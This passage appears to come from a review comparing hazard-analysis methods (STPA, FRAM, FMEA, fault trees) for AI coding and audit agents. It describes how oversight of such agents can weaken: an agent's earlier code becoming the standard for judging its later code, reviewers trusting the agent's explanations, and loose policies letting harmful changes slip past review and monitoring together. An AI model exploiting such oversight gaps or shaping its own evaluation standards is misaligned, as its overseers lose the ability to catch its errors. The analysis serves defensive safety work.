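- The agent's earlier code and tests become the standard by which people judge its later code.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation together with its code, and tend to confirm the explanation instead of checking the code independently.

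Carlucci and colleagues conclude that each method reveals a different kind of finding. Some of the difference comes from the level of detail, since the STECA model has 15 controllers and the STPA diagram has only three. The analyses were also not independent, because the team aligned the functions in the FRAM with the STPA diagram and linked the resulting patterns to hazards from the STPA. In one case, the STPA lists the hazard that an agent influences the standards used to evaluate it, and the FRAM explains how this could happen as the agent's code accumulates.

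All these findings are also unconfirmed. FRAM is meant for observing how people actually work, but the team had only documents about how they are supposed to work. The team did discard two FRAM patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and one because it amounted to ordinary software quality management.

Carlucci and colleagues rejected FMEA, fault trees and HAZOP without trying them. They argue that fault trees trace accidents to failed components and need an identifiable triggering event, and that FMEA is less suited to hazards that emerge from interactions.

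The weakening of several safeguards at once is a reason to doubt part of this argument, because a fault tree can represent it well. Let A be a harmful change written by the agent, R a failure of human review, and M a failure of monitoring to catch the change in time. Let P be company policies that have become too loose for both safeguards to work. The harmful change takes effect if

A × (R + P) × (M + P) = (A × P) + (A × R × M)

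Suppose review and monitoring each independently miss one harmful change in ten. Without P, one in 100 would get past both. If the policies are too loose 5% of the time, the figure rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about one in 17. Adding another safeguard under the same policies would help little, as with detectors that share a weakness. The analyst has to think of P to include it in the calculation, and FRAM encourages this because its diagram connects the policies to every activity they govern.

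A process FMEA could likewise include a row for a reviewer who accepts the agent's explanation without checking the code. The objection is stronger for slow changes. A fault tree with fixed probabilities and an FMEA with fixed scores each describe one moment, but the danger here is that the numbers get worse over several months. The team in Würzburg dealt with a similar problem by revising its FMEA after a year of use.

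### FMEA and fault trees on language-model agents

A limited search found no study that applies both STPA and either FMEA or fault trees to the same language-model agent. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) includes FMEA in a catalogue of risk strategies for systems built on language models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) discusses failure modes of groups of agents, such as errors that spread from one step to the next.

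In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) used a severity scale adapted from FMEA to sort the results of automatic monitoring. Their scale replaces FMEA's usual detection score with exposure. They studied an early-stage system that carries out an audit procedure on company documents, and ran it 220 times on 120 artificial sets of documents, some with planted errors. The monitors looked for problems within each run, across runs and in the structure of the system.

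The rules classified 10,210 findings as marginal and 243 as critical, and sent only the critical ones to a person. These totals are much larger than those of a hazard analysis because they count each occurrence separately. There were about 46 marginal findings per run, many of them repeats of the same defects.

FMEA found none of these problems because it was used only to rank what the monitors had found. Faults in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference between runs with planted errors and clean runs, so the monitors could not tell them apart. One such fault appeared in every run. Defenders of STPA would expect it to find this kind of fault before the system was switched on, and a process FMEA with a row for each connection might also find it. The audit system would be a good place to test both methods, because the monitoring results list real defects to check them against.
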